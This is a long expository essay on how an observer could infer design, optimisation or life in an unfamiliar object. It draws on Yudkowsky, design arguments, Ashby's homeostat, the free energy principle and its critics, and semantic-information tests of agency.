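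A compressible end state is thus good evidence against pure chance, but the cause may be a law of physics. One reader of Yudkowsky's essays compared a heap of mud with a salt crystal in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron, a solid with twelve regular pentagonal faces. Specifying the mud grain by grain would take an enormous amount of information, and nobody would think it was designed. The crystal has a very short description, yet it would be strong evidence of a maker, because salt normally grows in cubes and no crystal can grow naturally into a perfect dodecahedron. A cube of salt has an equally short description, but evaporation is enough to explain it, so an observer has to know how salt behaves to tell which crystal points to a maker.

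### Recognising solved subproblems

In another essay from 2008, Yudkowsky imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a machine with rapidly turning, perfectly meshed gears. Its cables are flexible, high-temperature superconductors carrying large currents. He has no idea what the machine is for, but he is confident that a mind made it. This seems to contradict his definition of intelligence as hitting narrow targets, since he cannot name the target.

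His explanation is that very different goals lead to some of the same smaller problems. Anyone who wants to do something repeatedly needs tools that keep their shape, as hard metal does. Anyone who generates mechanical force in one place and uses it in another needs a way to transmit it. Gears do this whatever the force is for, and superconducting cables do the same for electricity. An observer can recognise that someone has solved these smaller problems without knowing the final purpose.

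In terms of optimisation power, Yudkowsky replaces an unknown ranking with a known one. The explorer cannot rank objects by how much the makers would have liked them, but she can rank sets of wheels by how smoothly they pass on motion. She can then ask how often randomly shaped wheels, mounted at random distances, would do as well. Most would jam or never touch. She should also allow for the other functions she would have accepted as signs of design. If there are 1,000 in all, a random object is up to 1,000 times more likely to perform at least one of them, which takes up to 10 bits off her score. A gear train could easily still score highly after that deduction, but allowing for 2<sup>1,000</sup> acceptable goals would take up to 1,000 bits off the gravel's score, leaving too little to indicate design.

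One reader objected that this still assumes a purpose. A bomb is designed to fly apart, so an observer who takes durability as the sign of good design would judge it badly made. Passing on force is indeed also a purpose, though a simple one, and the method can miss machines that solve problems the observer has not thought of. But this does not make a train of meshing wheels likely to be an accident.

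The method assumes, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, that alien goals are regular, meaning that they do not change at random from one moment or place to the next. A durable tool is useful only to someone who will want the same kind of thing tomorrow. If a mind's goals were as random as television static, its actions would look random too, and nobody could detect it. Similarly, a visitor who saw aliens making cheesecakes in many places and at many times would conclude that they liked cheesecake, which assumes that likes persist. Yudkowsky claims that if we expect some regularity in what aliens want, we can expect certain solutions more than others. He does not claim that all minds share a particular goal, or even that every mind would need gears.

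*Detecting Intelligence with an Unknown Objective* (2017) applies similar reasoning to things that move. In its main example, some cars wander at random through a town whose streets branch out from a centre, and others take the shortest route to destinations that the observer does not know. The second group nearly always drive towards the centre first and then away from it, because most short routes run that way. The essay treats a central position as a resource, like money or stored energy, that leaves many options open. It suggests looking for systems that accumulate resources which are scarce, easy to store and easy to exchange for other things. In a simulated world, the observer would look for unusual, lasting concentrations of something that grow and shrink as the system gathers and spends it. The observer would also have to show that the spending achieves something, because a mountain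 glacier fits the same description: it concentrates ice, keeps it for centuries, gains mass in winter and loses it in summer.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure that doesn't specify any goals, based on the computing capacity that makes achieving goals possible. According to the paper, people informally judge intelligence in three steps. They dismiss things with very little capacity, such as rocks and rivers, then notice how many different correct responses a system gives in different situations, and finally discount responses that only rephrase earlier ones. This suits a system that an observer can question, but the grey block no longer responds to anything. Even with a working system, calling responses "correct" still requires a standard for ranking them.

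Altair suggests two further checks. An observer could move a process to new surroundings and see whether it still reaches the same kind of result, or look inside it for a stored goal, for sensors, and for moving parts that respond to what the sensors detect. The explorer could try only the second check on the block, unless she could restart it.

### Stars

In 2014, a participant in an online forum asked whether anyone could detect an optimiser from a record of what had happened, without access to its workings or comparing it to humans. He doubted that Yudkowsky's approach could do this, because a search for stable, ordered things would pick out stars as readily as people.

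The reply was that a star is a likely outcome for its ingredients, since a large enough cloud of hydrogen will normally collapse under its own gravity and form one. A pile of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen will almost never form a human being. Gravity alone explains the star, but explaining the human being requires a process with a great deal of optimisation power, which in this case was evolution.

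The participant who had raised the objection replied that humans are unlikely to form in space but are common on Earth, where a star would be most unlikely to form. He was right that the score depends on the starting point. One more person is no surprise on a planet that already has billions, but that baseline already includes the optimiser, because it includes earlier humans and the selection that produced them. The comparison works only if the baseline includes the raw materials and the laws of physics but excludes existing life. Under this baseline, a star scores close to zero and a human scores extremely high.

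This answers the objection for anyone who knows what hydrogen does. An astronomer with no theory of gravity could not have given this answer, and might have thought that a maker had made the Sun round and steady. The explorer is in a similar position whenever she meets a process she has never seen. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay made the same point about a pile of rubbish, which looks unnatural to us only because we know a lot about nature on Earth.

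### Natural selection

Living things pose a different problem for the explorer, because they still score highly against a correct baseline. Natural selection has no plan or explicit goal, but over millions of generations it favours organisms that reproduce more successfully. On Yudkowsky's argument, steady pressure of this kind leads to the same subproblems again and again, so one would expect evolution to find some of the solutions that engineers find.

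Evolution has even produced gears. *Interacting Gears Synchronize Propulsive Leg Movements in a Jumping Insect* (Burrows and Sutton, 2013) describes them in *Issus*, a small planthopper that cannot fly. The young insects have a row of teeth on a curved surface near the top of each hind leg. When the insect jumps, the two rows mesh and turn against each other, so that both legs push at the same time. The adults have no such teeth. The University of Bristol's *Functioning ‘mechanical gears’ seen in nature for the first time* notes that people had believed such mechanisms were exclusively human inventions, although the insects had them long before we did. In *Insect Jumps Powered By Mechanical ‘Gears’* (Than, 2013), Malcolm Burrows says that insects and engineers had converged on a solution to the same problem.

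Meshing gears are therefore good evidence of optimisation but, by themselves, poor evidence of a mind. To tell a mind's work from evolution's, the explorer might look for a way the object could have arisen without a maker. Someone in the 2014 discussion pointed out that a hammer has no visible means of arising unless somebody crafts it, and that nobody finds baby hammers in nature. A young *Issus*, by contrast, hatches from an egg and grows its gears. If the explorer found small blocks growing into large ones, she would have reason to suspect evolution. Even if she found none, an organism might have left the block behind, as a snail leaves its shell.

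### The design argument

Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay told him that he was close to repeating an old argument for the existence of God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God* explains that such arguments point to an observable feature of the world, take it as persuasive evidence of purpose, and conclude that an intelligent designer is the best explanation of it. The most famous version is from 1802, when the English clergyman William Paley imagined finding a watch on a heath. He thought the way its parts fit together would convince anyone that it had a maker, even someone who had never seen a watch made and could not work out what some of the parts were for. The explorer is in very nearly the same situation. Paley then argued that nature contains "every indication of contrivance" found in the watch, and to a far greater degree (quoted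 in *The design argument*).

Paley was right that chance does not assemble things like organisms, and he wrote before anyone had a good alternative to a designer. He even considered a watch that could produce other watches, and thought this would only increase our admiration for its maker. Fifty-seven years later, Charles Darwin showed that when copies vary and pass on their variations, and some leave more copies than others, parts that fit together can build up without a designer. Yudkowsky's defenders therefore accept Paley's observation about chance but reject his conclusion that organisms had a designer.

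The mathematician William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, gave the argument a modern form in the 1990s. He says an event has "specified complexity" if it is very improbable by chance and also matches a pattern that could be described independently of it. Requiring a pattern excludes the gravel heap in much the same way as Altair's short descriptions do. Dembski sets the limit for improbability at one in 10<sup>150</sup>, or about 500 bits. He considers this so small that the whole history of the universe has not offered enough opportunities for a specified event to happen by luck. He also requires that no law of nature explain the event, which excludes salt crystals.

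The weak point is what counts as chance. The gears of *Issus* might well pass the 500-bit limit if chance means atoms coming together at random, but biologists do not propose that the gears formed that way. The relevant probability is that of mutation and selection producing such gears over a very long time, and nobody knows how to calculate it. Similarly, the explorer can show that her block is not a random heap, but she cannot rule out natural processes that she has never heard of.

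In *The Design Argument*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2018) objects that an outcome's improbability by chance is not enough to infer design, because the outcome may be even more improbable if it was designed. For example, a 10-bit outcome can count against an optimiser expected to reach 100 bits. Chance produces a score between 10 and 11 bits about once in 2,048 attempts. If such an optimiser scores in that range at most once in 10,000 attempts, the outcome favours chance by nearly five to one. To weigh the two hypotheses, an observer needs the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence given an optimiser divided by its probability without one.

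Sober argues that supporters of design cannot supply the top half of this ratio. A designer who wanted animals to see, and was able to make eyes, would probably have made them, but one who wanted animals to be blind would not. The claim that there is a designer therefore gives no probability for eyes without an assumption about the designer's goals and abilities. Inferring the goal from the eyes themselves doesn't help, since that would make any outcome certain, as the made-up ranking did for the gravel. Paley's watch doesn't raise this difficulty because we know a good deal about what people want and can build. Sober asks for enough independent information to show that the evidence is more probable under design than under its rivals, which need not include the designer's exact goals.

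Montañez, in *Detecting Intelligence* (2016), defends the possibility of such inferences by comparing them with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. He argues that in both cases someone infers a mind from its products alone, so anyone who accepts the test cannot dismiss design inference as unscientific in principle. He replies to the objection that an unknown mind might be too unlike ours to recognise by saying that this would only make us overlook some minds, not see minds where there are none. He adds that if the products resemble ours, that is a sign that their maker does too, and cites the springs, compasses and gears that biologists have found in living things.

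The comparison with the Turing test is partly fair, but the judge in that test knows a lot about how people write. The reply about unknown minds also depends on minds being the only source of products like ours. Natural selection is another source, and the gears that Montañez lists are the ones that Burrows and Sutton found in the insect *Issus*. An observer who attributed every gear to a mind would make exactly the error that Montañez says the objection does not involve.

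### Whether aliens are a special case

The explorer can answer Sober better than Paley could, but not completely. She is asking about makers who live in the physical world and, unlike a supernatural designer, cannot move a load by willing it, so they need some way to apply force to it. If they evolved, they probably have fairly stable goals, since creatures whose aims changed at random from minute to minute would have trouble feeding themselves or raising young. These are assumptions about the makers, as Sober requires, and the explorer has reasons for them that do not come from the block.

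An investigator's probability estimates can be rough and still help her tell an artefact from a natural rock. Suppose that only one alien artefact in a million contains a train of meshing wheels, and that erosion and crystal growth produce such a train in fewer than one rock in 10<sup>15</sup>. The wheels then favour a maker over geology by at least a billion to one. Her estimates could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and she would still have strong evidence of a maker, unless she thought alien makers extraordinarily rare to begin with.

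She can say much less about whether the wheels evolved, because she doesn't know what this planet's organisms can grow. The material of the wheels might help. The gears of *Issus* are made of cuticle, like the rest of the insect's outer covering. If the block's wheels were made of an alloy that forms only at temperatures high enough to destroy living tissue, no organism could have grown them directly, and something must have built them.

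A builder need not be very intelligent, however. Termites raise elaborate mounds, but each species builds much the same kind every time. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence requires success in many domains, and a gear train is evidence of success in only one. The explorer would have stronger evidence of intelligence if she also found cables, lenses and pumps nearby, especially if they solved problems that the builders' ancestors could never have faced.

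## Keeping a system in improbable states

The grey block can lie on its plain for centuries without doing anything. The slurry in the rock hollow takes work to stay warm through the night and to close again after a rod has gone through it. The maintenance account concerns what makes this work possible and whether it is a mark of life.

### Negative entropy

Almost everything that happens in a body raises its entropy. If nothing opposed this, the body would drift towards equilibrium, which for an organism means death. Schrödinger argued that food prevents this by supplying order. He ruled out matter as such, because any atom of nitrogen is as good as another, and energy, because an adult's energy content stays constant and one calorie is worth as much as any other. Food consists of highly ordered compounds, which the body returns to its surroundings in a much less ordered state. Entropy is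 k log D, where D measures disorder, so its negative, k log (1/D), measures order. This is the "negative entropy" that he thought organisms feed on. Plants get most of theirs from sunlight.

Some physicists doubted this, and Schrödinger later added a note in reply. Francis Simon had pointed out that the argument does not explain why we cannot live on charcoal or diamond. A piece of coal, together with the oxygen needed to burn it, is also highly ordered. Schrödinger conceded that the energy in food matters after all, and that he had been wrong to mock restaurant menus that listed it. A body needs energy to move and to replace the heat it loses, and it gets rid of the entropy it produces by losing heat.

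Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never falls. An organism does not break this law, because it is not isolated. A resting person gives off roughly 100 joules of heat a second. The entropy this adds to a room is the heat divided by the room's absolute temperature, so at 20°C (293 kelvin) the room gains about 0.34 joules per kelvin every second. The person's own entropy hardly changes, so the total for person and room rises. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, write that living systems conform to the second law exceptionally well and keep their structure while doing so.

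The explorer can apply this argument by looking for what the slurry takes in, measuring the heat it gives off, and checking whether it cools and breaks up when she cuts off the supply. Astronomers can ask similar questions about the atmosphere of a whole planet. But although every organism needs a supply of energy to stay ordered, so do many lifeless things, such as a hurricane, which breaks up when it loses its warm water.

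### Ashby's homeostat

In the 1940s and 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby studied how organisms direct this work. He called a variable essential if an organism must keep it within certain limits to survive, such as body temperature or the level of carbon dioxide in the blood. When something pushes an essential variable towards a limit, the change sets off a mechanism that opposes it. Some of these mechanisms work inside the body and others work through the surroundings, but Ashby regarded both as the same process. A thirsty fish only has to swallow, while a thirsty antelope has to search for a river, travel to it and find a way down the bank.

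Ashby described learning in the same terms. A kitten that has never seen a fire may walk onto it, or sit too far away to get warm. An experienced cat moves back when the fire flares up and closer when it burns low, which keeps its skin temperature within limits. Ashby considered behaviour adapted when it keeps variables like this one within limits.

To test whether a system keeps itself in an improbable state, an observer should disturb it and watch what it does. But a ball in a valley also returns after a push, and Ashby warned against reading too much into a return. If an obstacle blocks the direct way back, a stable system may take a roundabout route, and the observer may credit it with foresight when its structure allowed no other path.

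He was more interested in systems that change their own organisation when an essential variable leaves its limits, and keep changing it until the variable returns. He called them ultrastable, and built one, the homeostat, to show that they were possible. Di Paolo (2006) describes it as an electromagnetic device made of four ultrastable units that Ashby could connect in different ways. A summary of Ashby's work on the blog Strix Research explains that each unit had a pivoted magnet on top, and that the main variables were the angles of the four magnets from their central positions. The magnets affected one another through electric currents. If one swung too far, a stepping switch changed how its unit responded to the others. The new setting was arbitrary, and if the magnets still swung too far, the switch stepped again. The machine came to rest at the first arrangement that kept them near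 the centre.

Strix Research also describes an experiment with three units in a loop. Unit 1 drove unit 2 through a stepping switch, unit 2 drove unit 3 through a link that the operator set by hand, and unit 3 drove unit 1 in the direction opposite to its own movement. When the operator forced unit 1 down, the effect travelled round the loop and pushed it back up. When the operator reversed the hand-set link, the loop added to the push instead of opposing it. The magnets then swung out of range, and the switch stepped until unit 2 responded to unit 1 in the opposite way, which made the loop stable again.

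According to Di Paolo, many systems can correct a disturbance with their existing arrangement, but only some can reorganise when that arrangement stops working, and these can be said to have learned. He applied the idea to a light-seeking robot whose left and right vision he had swapped. The robot's essential variables were the activity levels of its artificial neurons, and it adapted to the swap by changing the connections between them.

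Besides pushing rods through the slurry, the explorer could therefore change its conditions so that its usual response makes matters worse, and see whether it finds a new one. The homeostat would pass this test and a ball in a valley would not, although the homeostat was not alive and found its solutions by blind trial. Ashby had also chosen the homeostat's limits. An animal dies if its temperature stays out of range, but nothing happened to the homeostat if a magnet did.

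Survival is also a doubtful measure of intelligence. Ashby asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes. He found no easy answer, and said he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures.

### The free energy principle

Ashby chose his machine's essential variables and knew where the machine ended, but the explorer doesn't know the slurry's essential variables or its boundary. The free energy principle is an attempt to define both statistically. Much of the later debate concerns the version that the neuroscientist Karl Friston set out in *Life as we know it* (2013).

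The argument first sorts the states of the world into four groups. Internal states belong to the inside of a system and external states to its surroundings. Sensory states carry influence inwards, and active states carry it outwards. The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket, which means that once we know them, the internal and external states are statistically independent. A cell's membrane and the scaffolding beneath it might form such a blanket. If the slurry's skin is a Markov blanket and the explorer knows everything about its present state, she can learn nothing more about the interior from the weather outside.

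The next step assumes that the system has settled into a steady state, so each of its states has a fixed long-run probability, equal to the fraction of time the system spends in it. The surprisal of a state is the negative logarithm of this probability, or the state's improbability in bits, and the average surprisal is the entropy. A system that keeps returning to a small set of states therefore has a low average surprisal, which is what persistence means in this theory. The same states might be extremely improbable if nothing maintained the system, but their surprisal is low because the theory calculates it from how often the system occupies them, not from the baseline distribution.

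No organism can work out its surprisal directly, since this would require knowing how probable its sensory states are under every possible condition outside. The theory therefore turns to variational free energy, a quantity from statistics that differs from the free energy of thermodynamics. In a simple form, it is

F = −log<sub>2</sub> p(b) + D(q‖p) ≥ −log<sub>2</sub> p(b).

The state of the blanket is b, and −log<sub>2</sub> p(b) is its surprisal. The system's internal state represents a guess, q, about the external states, and p gives their actual probabilities when the blanket is in state b. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p, which is the sum of q log<sub>2</sub>(q/p) over the external states. D is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprisal.

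Suppose that the slurry's skin is warm a quarter of the time and cool the rest, and that when it is warm, the chance that it is day outside is 80 per cent. A warm skin has a surprisal of 2 bits. The free energy depends on the guess:

| Probability that the guess gives to day | Divergence from the truth (bits) | Free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 3.2 |

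A better guess can bring the free energy down to 2 bits, but the slurry has to act to lower it further. If it sweats and cools its skin, it enters a state that it occupies three quarters of the time, with a surprisal of 0.42 bits. Suppose that when the skin is cool, the chance of day is 40 per cent. A slurry that still guesses 80 per cent has a free energy of 0.9 bits, and one that revises its guess to 40 per cent reaches the minimum of 0.42 bits. In this theory, perception corresponds to improving the guess, and action to moving into less surprising states.

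In earlier versions of the theory, organisms had to minimise free energy to avoid falling apart. Friston thought this somewhat circular and reversed the argument. He started with any system that has a Markov blanket and a steady state, and argued that its internal and active states tend on average to move towards the states the system occupies most often. Those states depend partly on what is outside the system, so the system will look as if it were inferring what is outside and acting to keep itself intact. This claim is about how the system looks, and when Ramstead and colleagues write that internal states encode "beliefs", they mean only probability distributions, not anything the system holds to be true.

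### The simulated soup

To support the argument, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 particles. Each had a position, a velocity and three chaotically varying numbers that represented its chemical or electrical state. Nearby particles influenced one another's numbers. They attracted each other when their numbers were in step, and repelled each other strongly at very short range. Friction slowed them, and a weak force drew them all towards the centre. A random third of the particles could not influence any other particle's numbers.

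Some settings produced something like a gas or a crystal, but with most settings the particles flew apart, fell back, and after about 1,000 simulated seconds settled into a cluster that kept moving. Friston ran the simulation for 2,048 seconds and recorded which particles had been close enough to interact during the last 256. From this he built a table that linked each particle to those it influenced, those that influenced it, and those that influenced a third particle along with it. He then used a standard method to find the most tightly connected group in the network, and classed the eight particles that belonged to it most strongly as internal. The particles linked to these eight formed the blanket, and the remaining 82 were external.

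The eight internal particles lay close together, surrounded by the blanket. Within the blanket, the active particles supported an outer layer of sensory particles, somewhat as a cell's scaffolding supports its membrane. The particles that could not influence others had ended up at the edge of the soup.

Friston next tested whether activity inside the blanket could predict movement outside it. For comparison, he reversed the external particles' movements in time, which destroys any real link with the inside. Five of the 82 external particles were more predictable than the most predictable one in the reversed data, and he put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052. The most predictable particle was the one furthest from the internal particles. These results show a statistical link, but such links are common. He compares it to pendulum clocks synchronising through tiny movements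 of the beam they share, and few people would say that one clock infers the other.

His last test resembled studies of brain damage. He stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours' numbers, then followed the soup for another 512 seconds. The structure held together when undamaged, but any of the three kinds of damage broke it up, most drastically when the internal particles could no longer affect one another.

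The simulation is weaker evidence than it may seem. Because the method always labels eight particles as internal, it would have found an inside in any soup. The damage test is more informative, since it shows that interactions between its members held the cluster together. But the particles attract only when they are in step, so they unsurprisingly drifted apart when some could no longer pull others into step. Friston offers the simulation as a proof of principle and says it is far from explaining how a real cell arose.

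### Finding boundaries that move

A method that gives each particle a fixed label has trouble with organisms, which constantly replace their matter. A carbon atom in a loaf of bread may be part of a person tomorrow and part of the air next week. The algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) labels every element at each moment as part of an object, its boundary or the environment, and these labels can change over time. An element can move between object and environment only by first becoming part of the boundary.

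The algorithm summarises the object, the boundary and the environment with a few hidden variables each, and allows the object's variables and the environment's to affect each other only through the boundary's. It alternates between estimating the labels from the hidden variables and the hidden variables from the labels, until neither changes much. Even when boundaries are fixed, the number of possible blankets grows so fast with the number of elements that the algorithm cannot try them all. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the run that scored best on a measure of both fit and simplicity.

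| Test system | What the algorithm found |
|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass on each other's momentum | Most often, the moving balls were the object and the nearly still ones the environment, with a boundary that appeared briefly at each collision. In the next most common solution, the still balls were the boundary between the moving balls on the left and those on the right. |
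| A burning fuse | The burning zone was the object and its front and back edges were the boundary. When the flame went out, the object disappeared. |
| The Lorenz attractor, a point that circles chaotically around two centres | The point counted as object near one centre, as environment near the other, and as boundary on the way between them. |
| A simulated cell that assembles itself from particles | The algorithm could use up to eleven objects and used five: a disordered state, a simple and a complex membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus. |

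An older method that assumed fixed boundaries always found a single object in the cradle, centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The new algorithm's results were much closer to what a person sees, but some were odd. On some runs it labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, although these solutions scored lower. In the best solution, the hidden variable for the environment tracked the flame's position better than the one for the flame itself, which mainly followed the release of heat.

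For the explorer, the algorithm might show where the slurry ends, even if its edge moves and its matter comes and goes. It would not show whether the slurry is alive, because it found objects in all four test systems, none of which was alive. Beck and Ramstead also say that this version cannot reliably predict what a system will do next. It assumes the dynamics are linear, so it treats any more complicated behaviour as noise.

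### Gaps in the mathematics

The claim that internal states appear to infer external ones has drawn detailed mathematical criticism. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) argues that supporters of the theory have used "Markov blanket" for two different conditions. The first is that the inside and the outside never influence each other directly, and the second is that they are statistically independent once we know the blanket's present state. Using examples with only four variables, the paper shows that each condition can hold without the other. For instance, two people who communicate only through a messenger meet the first condition, but they may both remember last week's messages, so knowing what the messenger is carrying today does not make their thoughts independent.

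Even when both conditions hold, the step from movement to inference can fail. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems in which no guess encoded by the internal states alone satisfies the equations of the 2013 argument. They also found systems in which a suitable guess exists but is arbitrarily far from the truth. Friston had reasoned that the divergence between guess and truth must be at its minimum because its slope is zero, but the slope is also zero if the divergence is the same everywhere. For example, if the slurry's guess were always 1.2 bits from the truth, it would always be wrong, and no small change in the slurry's state would bring it closer.

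In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied to an earlier version of this critique. They accepted some of the points but denied that any undermined the principle. They wrote that the principle applies only when both conditions hold, a requirement that early papers had not made explicit. They found it unremarkable that the divergence has no upper limit, since inference can be approximate.

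They also relied on a newer version of the theory, in which the guess depends on the average internal state for a given state of the blanket rather than on the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues agree that their counterexamples do not apply to this version, but regard it as a different theory. The blanket's state determines this average, so it is unclear why the beliefs should be said to be held inside. A theory that places the beliefs in the slurry's skin gives the explorer no reason to think that anything inside is keeping track of the world.

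Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how many systems meet the theory's conditions. They studied linear systems with random noise and weak links between their parts, which are about the simplest systems that could meet them. Most did not. Those that did generally needed neighbouring parts to influence each other equally strongly, which is unusual in living things because they sense their surroundings and act on them in very different ways.

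Aguilera and colleagues found a further problem in the systems that did qualify. The theory describes the average direction in which a system moves when its blanket is in a given state, but how the system's most likely state changes over time also depends on its history. In simulations the two soon diverged, even with very little noise. The researchers compare the theory's description to saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which gives little information about what any one animal will do.

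Supporters have mainly answered the first of these points. *One person's modus ponens* (Ramstead, 2022), a comment on a different critique, cites a proof that the probability of finding a Markov blanket in a system approaches one as the system gains variables. The proof uses a weaker kind of blanket, which may leave a slight dependence between inside and outside. Beck and Ramstead add that newer versions of the theory deal with whole histories instead of momentary states. If we know the blanket's entire history, the inside and outside are independent whenever they do not act on each other directly. This would solve the problem of the messenger, since we would know last week's messages too.

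These are reasonable answers to the charge that the theory covers too little. But they make the theory less useful as a detector, because if nearly every large system has a blanket, we learn very little about the slurry by finding one there.

### Whether the boundaries are real

The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected in 2022 that Markov blankets, a tool for building models, were being treated as features of the world. The tool comes from the study of networks of variables, where a blanket shows which variables a statistician can ignore. The blanket depends on which variables the statistician put into the model. It need not match a physical edge such as a membrane, and a system may have more than one blanket.

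Beck and Ramstead concede much of this. They write that any small element has a blanket at any moment, so having one cannot be enough to make something an object. Their algorithm chooses among blankets by looking for the simplest description of the whole system, and they do not claim that its labels have any deeper significance. They consider a label good if it helps us predict. For example, we can use the label "proton" to predict a thing's charge and mass without considering what goes on inside it. Ramstead and colleagues likewise call the free energy principle a method of modelling that starts by stipulating what counts as a thing, not a statement about what things really are.

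This makes the theory easier to defend, but the explorer then cannot treat a blanket, unlike a membrane, as a discovery about the slurry. She can still test whether treating the slurry as one object improves her predictions. If it does, she has found a thing, but a proton would also pass this test.

Another dispute is over whether every interesting system has a Markov blanket. Vicente Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that some have none, and that the theory does not cover these because it applies only to systems with blankets. Ramstead accepts that this reasoning is valid but rejects the claim that some interesting systems lack blankets, citing the proof about large systems. Friston himself had written in 2013 that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern almost at once. Beck and Ramstead answer this with the burning fuse. They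 place the boundary where the temperature reaches the point of ignition, and let it travel along the fuse while the matter stays behind.

In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), the philosopher Kathryn Nave argues that living things survive by changing, not by staying in fixed states. A tadpole that kept to the states typical of tadpoles would never become a frog. Judged by its first weeks, the animal's later states have enormous surprisal, yet it has persisted. Friston had already called the steady state a simplification in 2013, one that holds only over a limited period. Ramstead, answering similar worries before Nave's book, wrote that a drifting set point is still a set point, and that the theory needs extra structure to describe the drift. A theory that describes whole life histories could also treat growing legs as a typical part of a frog's life.

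That reply works if the observer has seen other frogs, because she can then estimate what a typical life looks like and compare a new tadpole with it. The explorer has only one slurry. If she watches what it does and then calls that history typical, the history's surprisal will be low whatever the slurry does, just as a heap of gravel gets a perfect score on a ranking invented to fit it.

### Stones

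If the free energy principle describes everything that persists, it also describes stones. A stone can outlast any animal. Its surface separates its inside from its surroundings, and its state hardly varies, so its average surprisal is very low. Its core also carries information about the outside, since it is warmer after a run of sunny days.

Friston asked whether his argument implied lifelike behaviour everywhere, since there are probably countless Markov blankets in the universe. He suggested that those of living things might have especially low entropy, but acknowledged that a petrified stone has low entropy too. He added that living things move through a wide range of states while repeatedly returning to a limited number of them. He thought this circulation might distinguish living things, but largely left it out of the 2013 argument. Requiring this circulation would exclude the stone,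 but a pendulum clock also moves constantly and keeps returning to the same states.

The explorer therefore cannot tell from the principle alone whether the slurry is alive. She can use it to draw the slurry's boundary and then measure certain quantities, but she would learn more by interfering with the slurry. If it falls apart when she cuts off its energy supply, then unlike a stone, it needs energy to persist. If it finds a new response when the old one stops working, then unlike a ball in a valley, it can adapt. If it breaks up when she blocks the signals between its parts, those signals were helping to hold it together. A hurricane would pass the first test and perhaps the third, so she would also have to find out whether the slurry uses information about its surroundings to survive. She could do this by scrambling that information and seeing whether the slurry lasts as long.

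## Testing whether a system uses information to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, proposed a test that counts a system's persistence only where it depends on information the system has about its surroundings. A stone's core carries information about the weather, but the stone would last just as long without it. A bird that hides food, however, may starve if it misremembers where.

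Kolchinsky and Wolpert call any statistical link between a system and its environment "syntactic information". They call the part that affects whether the system continues to exist "semantic information". This information is meaningful to the system only in the sense that the system's existence depends on it.

### The scrambling test

To apply the test, an observer first decides what counts as the system and what as its environment, how long to follow them, and how probable each starting condition is. She then calculates the mutual information between the system and its environment, which is the number of bits by which knowing the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other. If food is equally likely to be in either of two places and an animal remembers which one, the animal has 1 bit of information about the food's location.

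She also needs a viability function, which measures how well the system has kept itself in existence by the end of the chosen time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, V = −S, where S is the entropy of the system's final state. They use it because very few arrangements of an organism's atoms are alive. For the bacterium *E. coli*, they cite an estimate of about one in 2<sup>46,000,000</sup>. A system whose probability is spread over many states is unlikely to be in one of these few, so an organism needs low entropy to stay alive.

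The observer then scrambles the information, which means breaking the match between system and environment while leaving each of them otherwise as it was. If many animals each know where the food is in their own territory, she could shuffle the animals among the territories. The animals would still have memories and the territories would still have food, but the memories would no longer fit. The change in viability is the value of information:

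value of information = V(actual) − V(scrambled) = S(scrambled) − S(actual).

A full scramble shows whether information matters, but not how much of it. Suppose the animal that knows which of two places holds the food also has 1,000 bits of information about the pebbles on the ground, which never affect its survival. The observer can find the useful part by scrambling only some of the information, so that the animal can no longer tell certain situations apart. Semantic information is the least mutual information that such a scramble can leave while keeping viability at its original level. Here it is 1 bit out of 1,001. Semantic efficiency is the semantic information divided by the total mutual information, or about 0.001 here.

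Kolchinsky and Wolpert also ran a small computer model. Food is equally likely to be anywhere in a row of five places. A food-seeker starts in the middle, knows where the food is and moves towards it. It can eat food in its own place or one next to it. It dies after five steps without eating, and the model gives the dead state 100 bits of entropy.

| What the food-seeker can tell apart | Information kept | Viability after five steps |
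|---|---|---|
| All five places | 2.32 bits | Full |
| The left end, the middle three as a group, and the right end | 1.37 bits | Full |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 22.1 bits lower |

The food-seeker can eat from any of the middle three places without moving, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. Its semantic information is therefore 1.37 bits, and its semantic efficiency is about 0.6. When all its information is scrambled, it heads for a random place and misses the food about a quarter of the time, so its viability drops.

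The amount of semantic information does not show whether the information helps. In a second version of the model, the agent moves away from food. It still has 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the value of that information is −13.7 bits, so the agent would do better if it had less. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, give a similar example with two controllers. Each senses a random signal of 0 or 1, remembers it and has to produce a matching response. The chance of error is 10 per cent in sensing, 5 per cent in memory and 10 per cent in acting. One controller acts on the signal it remembers and the other on the opposite signal. The same amount of information passes through each stage of both controllers, but the first succeeds 78.8 per cent of the time and the second 21.2 per cent.

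LuValle and colleagues also proved that a controller needs information for this task. If the signals are unpredictable and no single response suits them all, a controller that succeeds 78.8 per cent of the time must pass at least about 0.25 bits through every stage. But information does not guarantee this kind of control, so an observer needs to check whether its value is positive or negative as well as how much there is.

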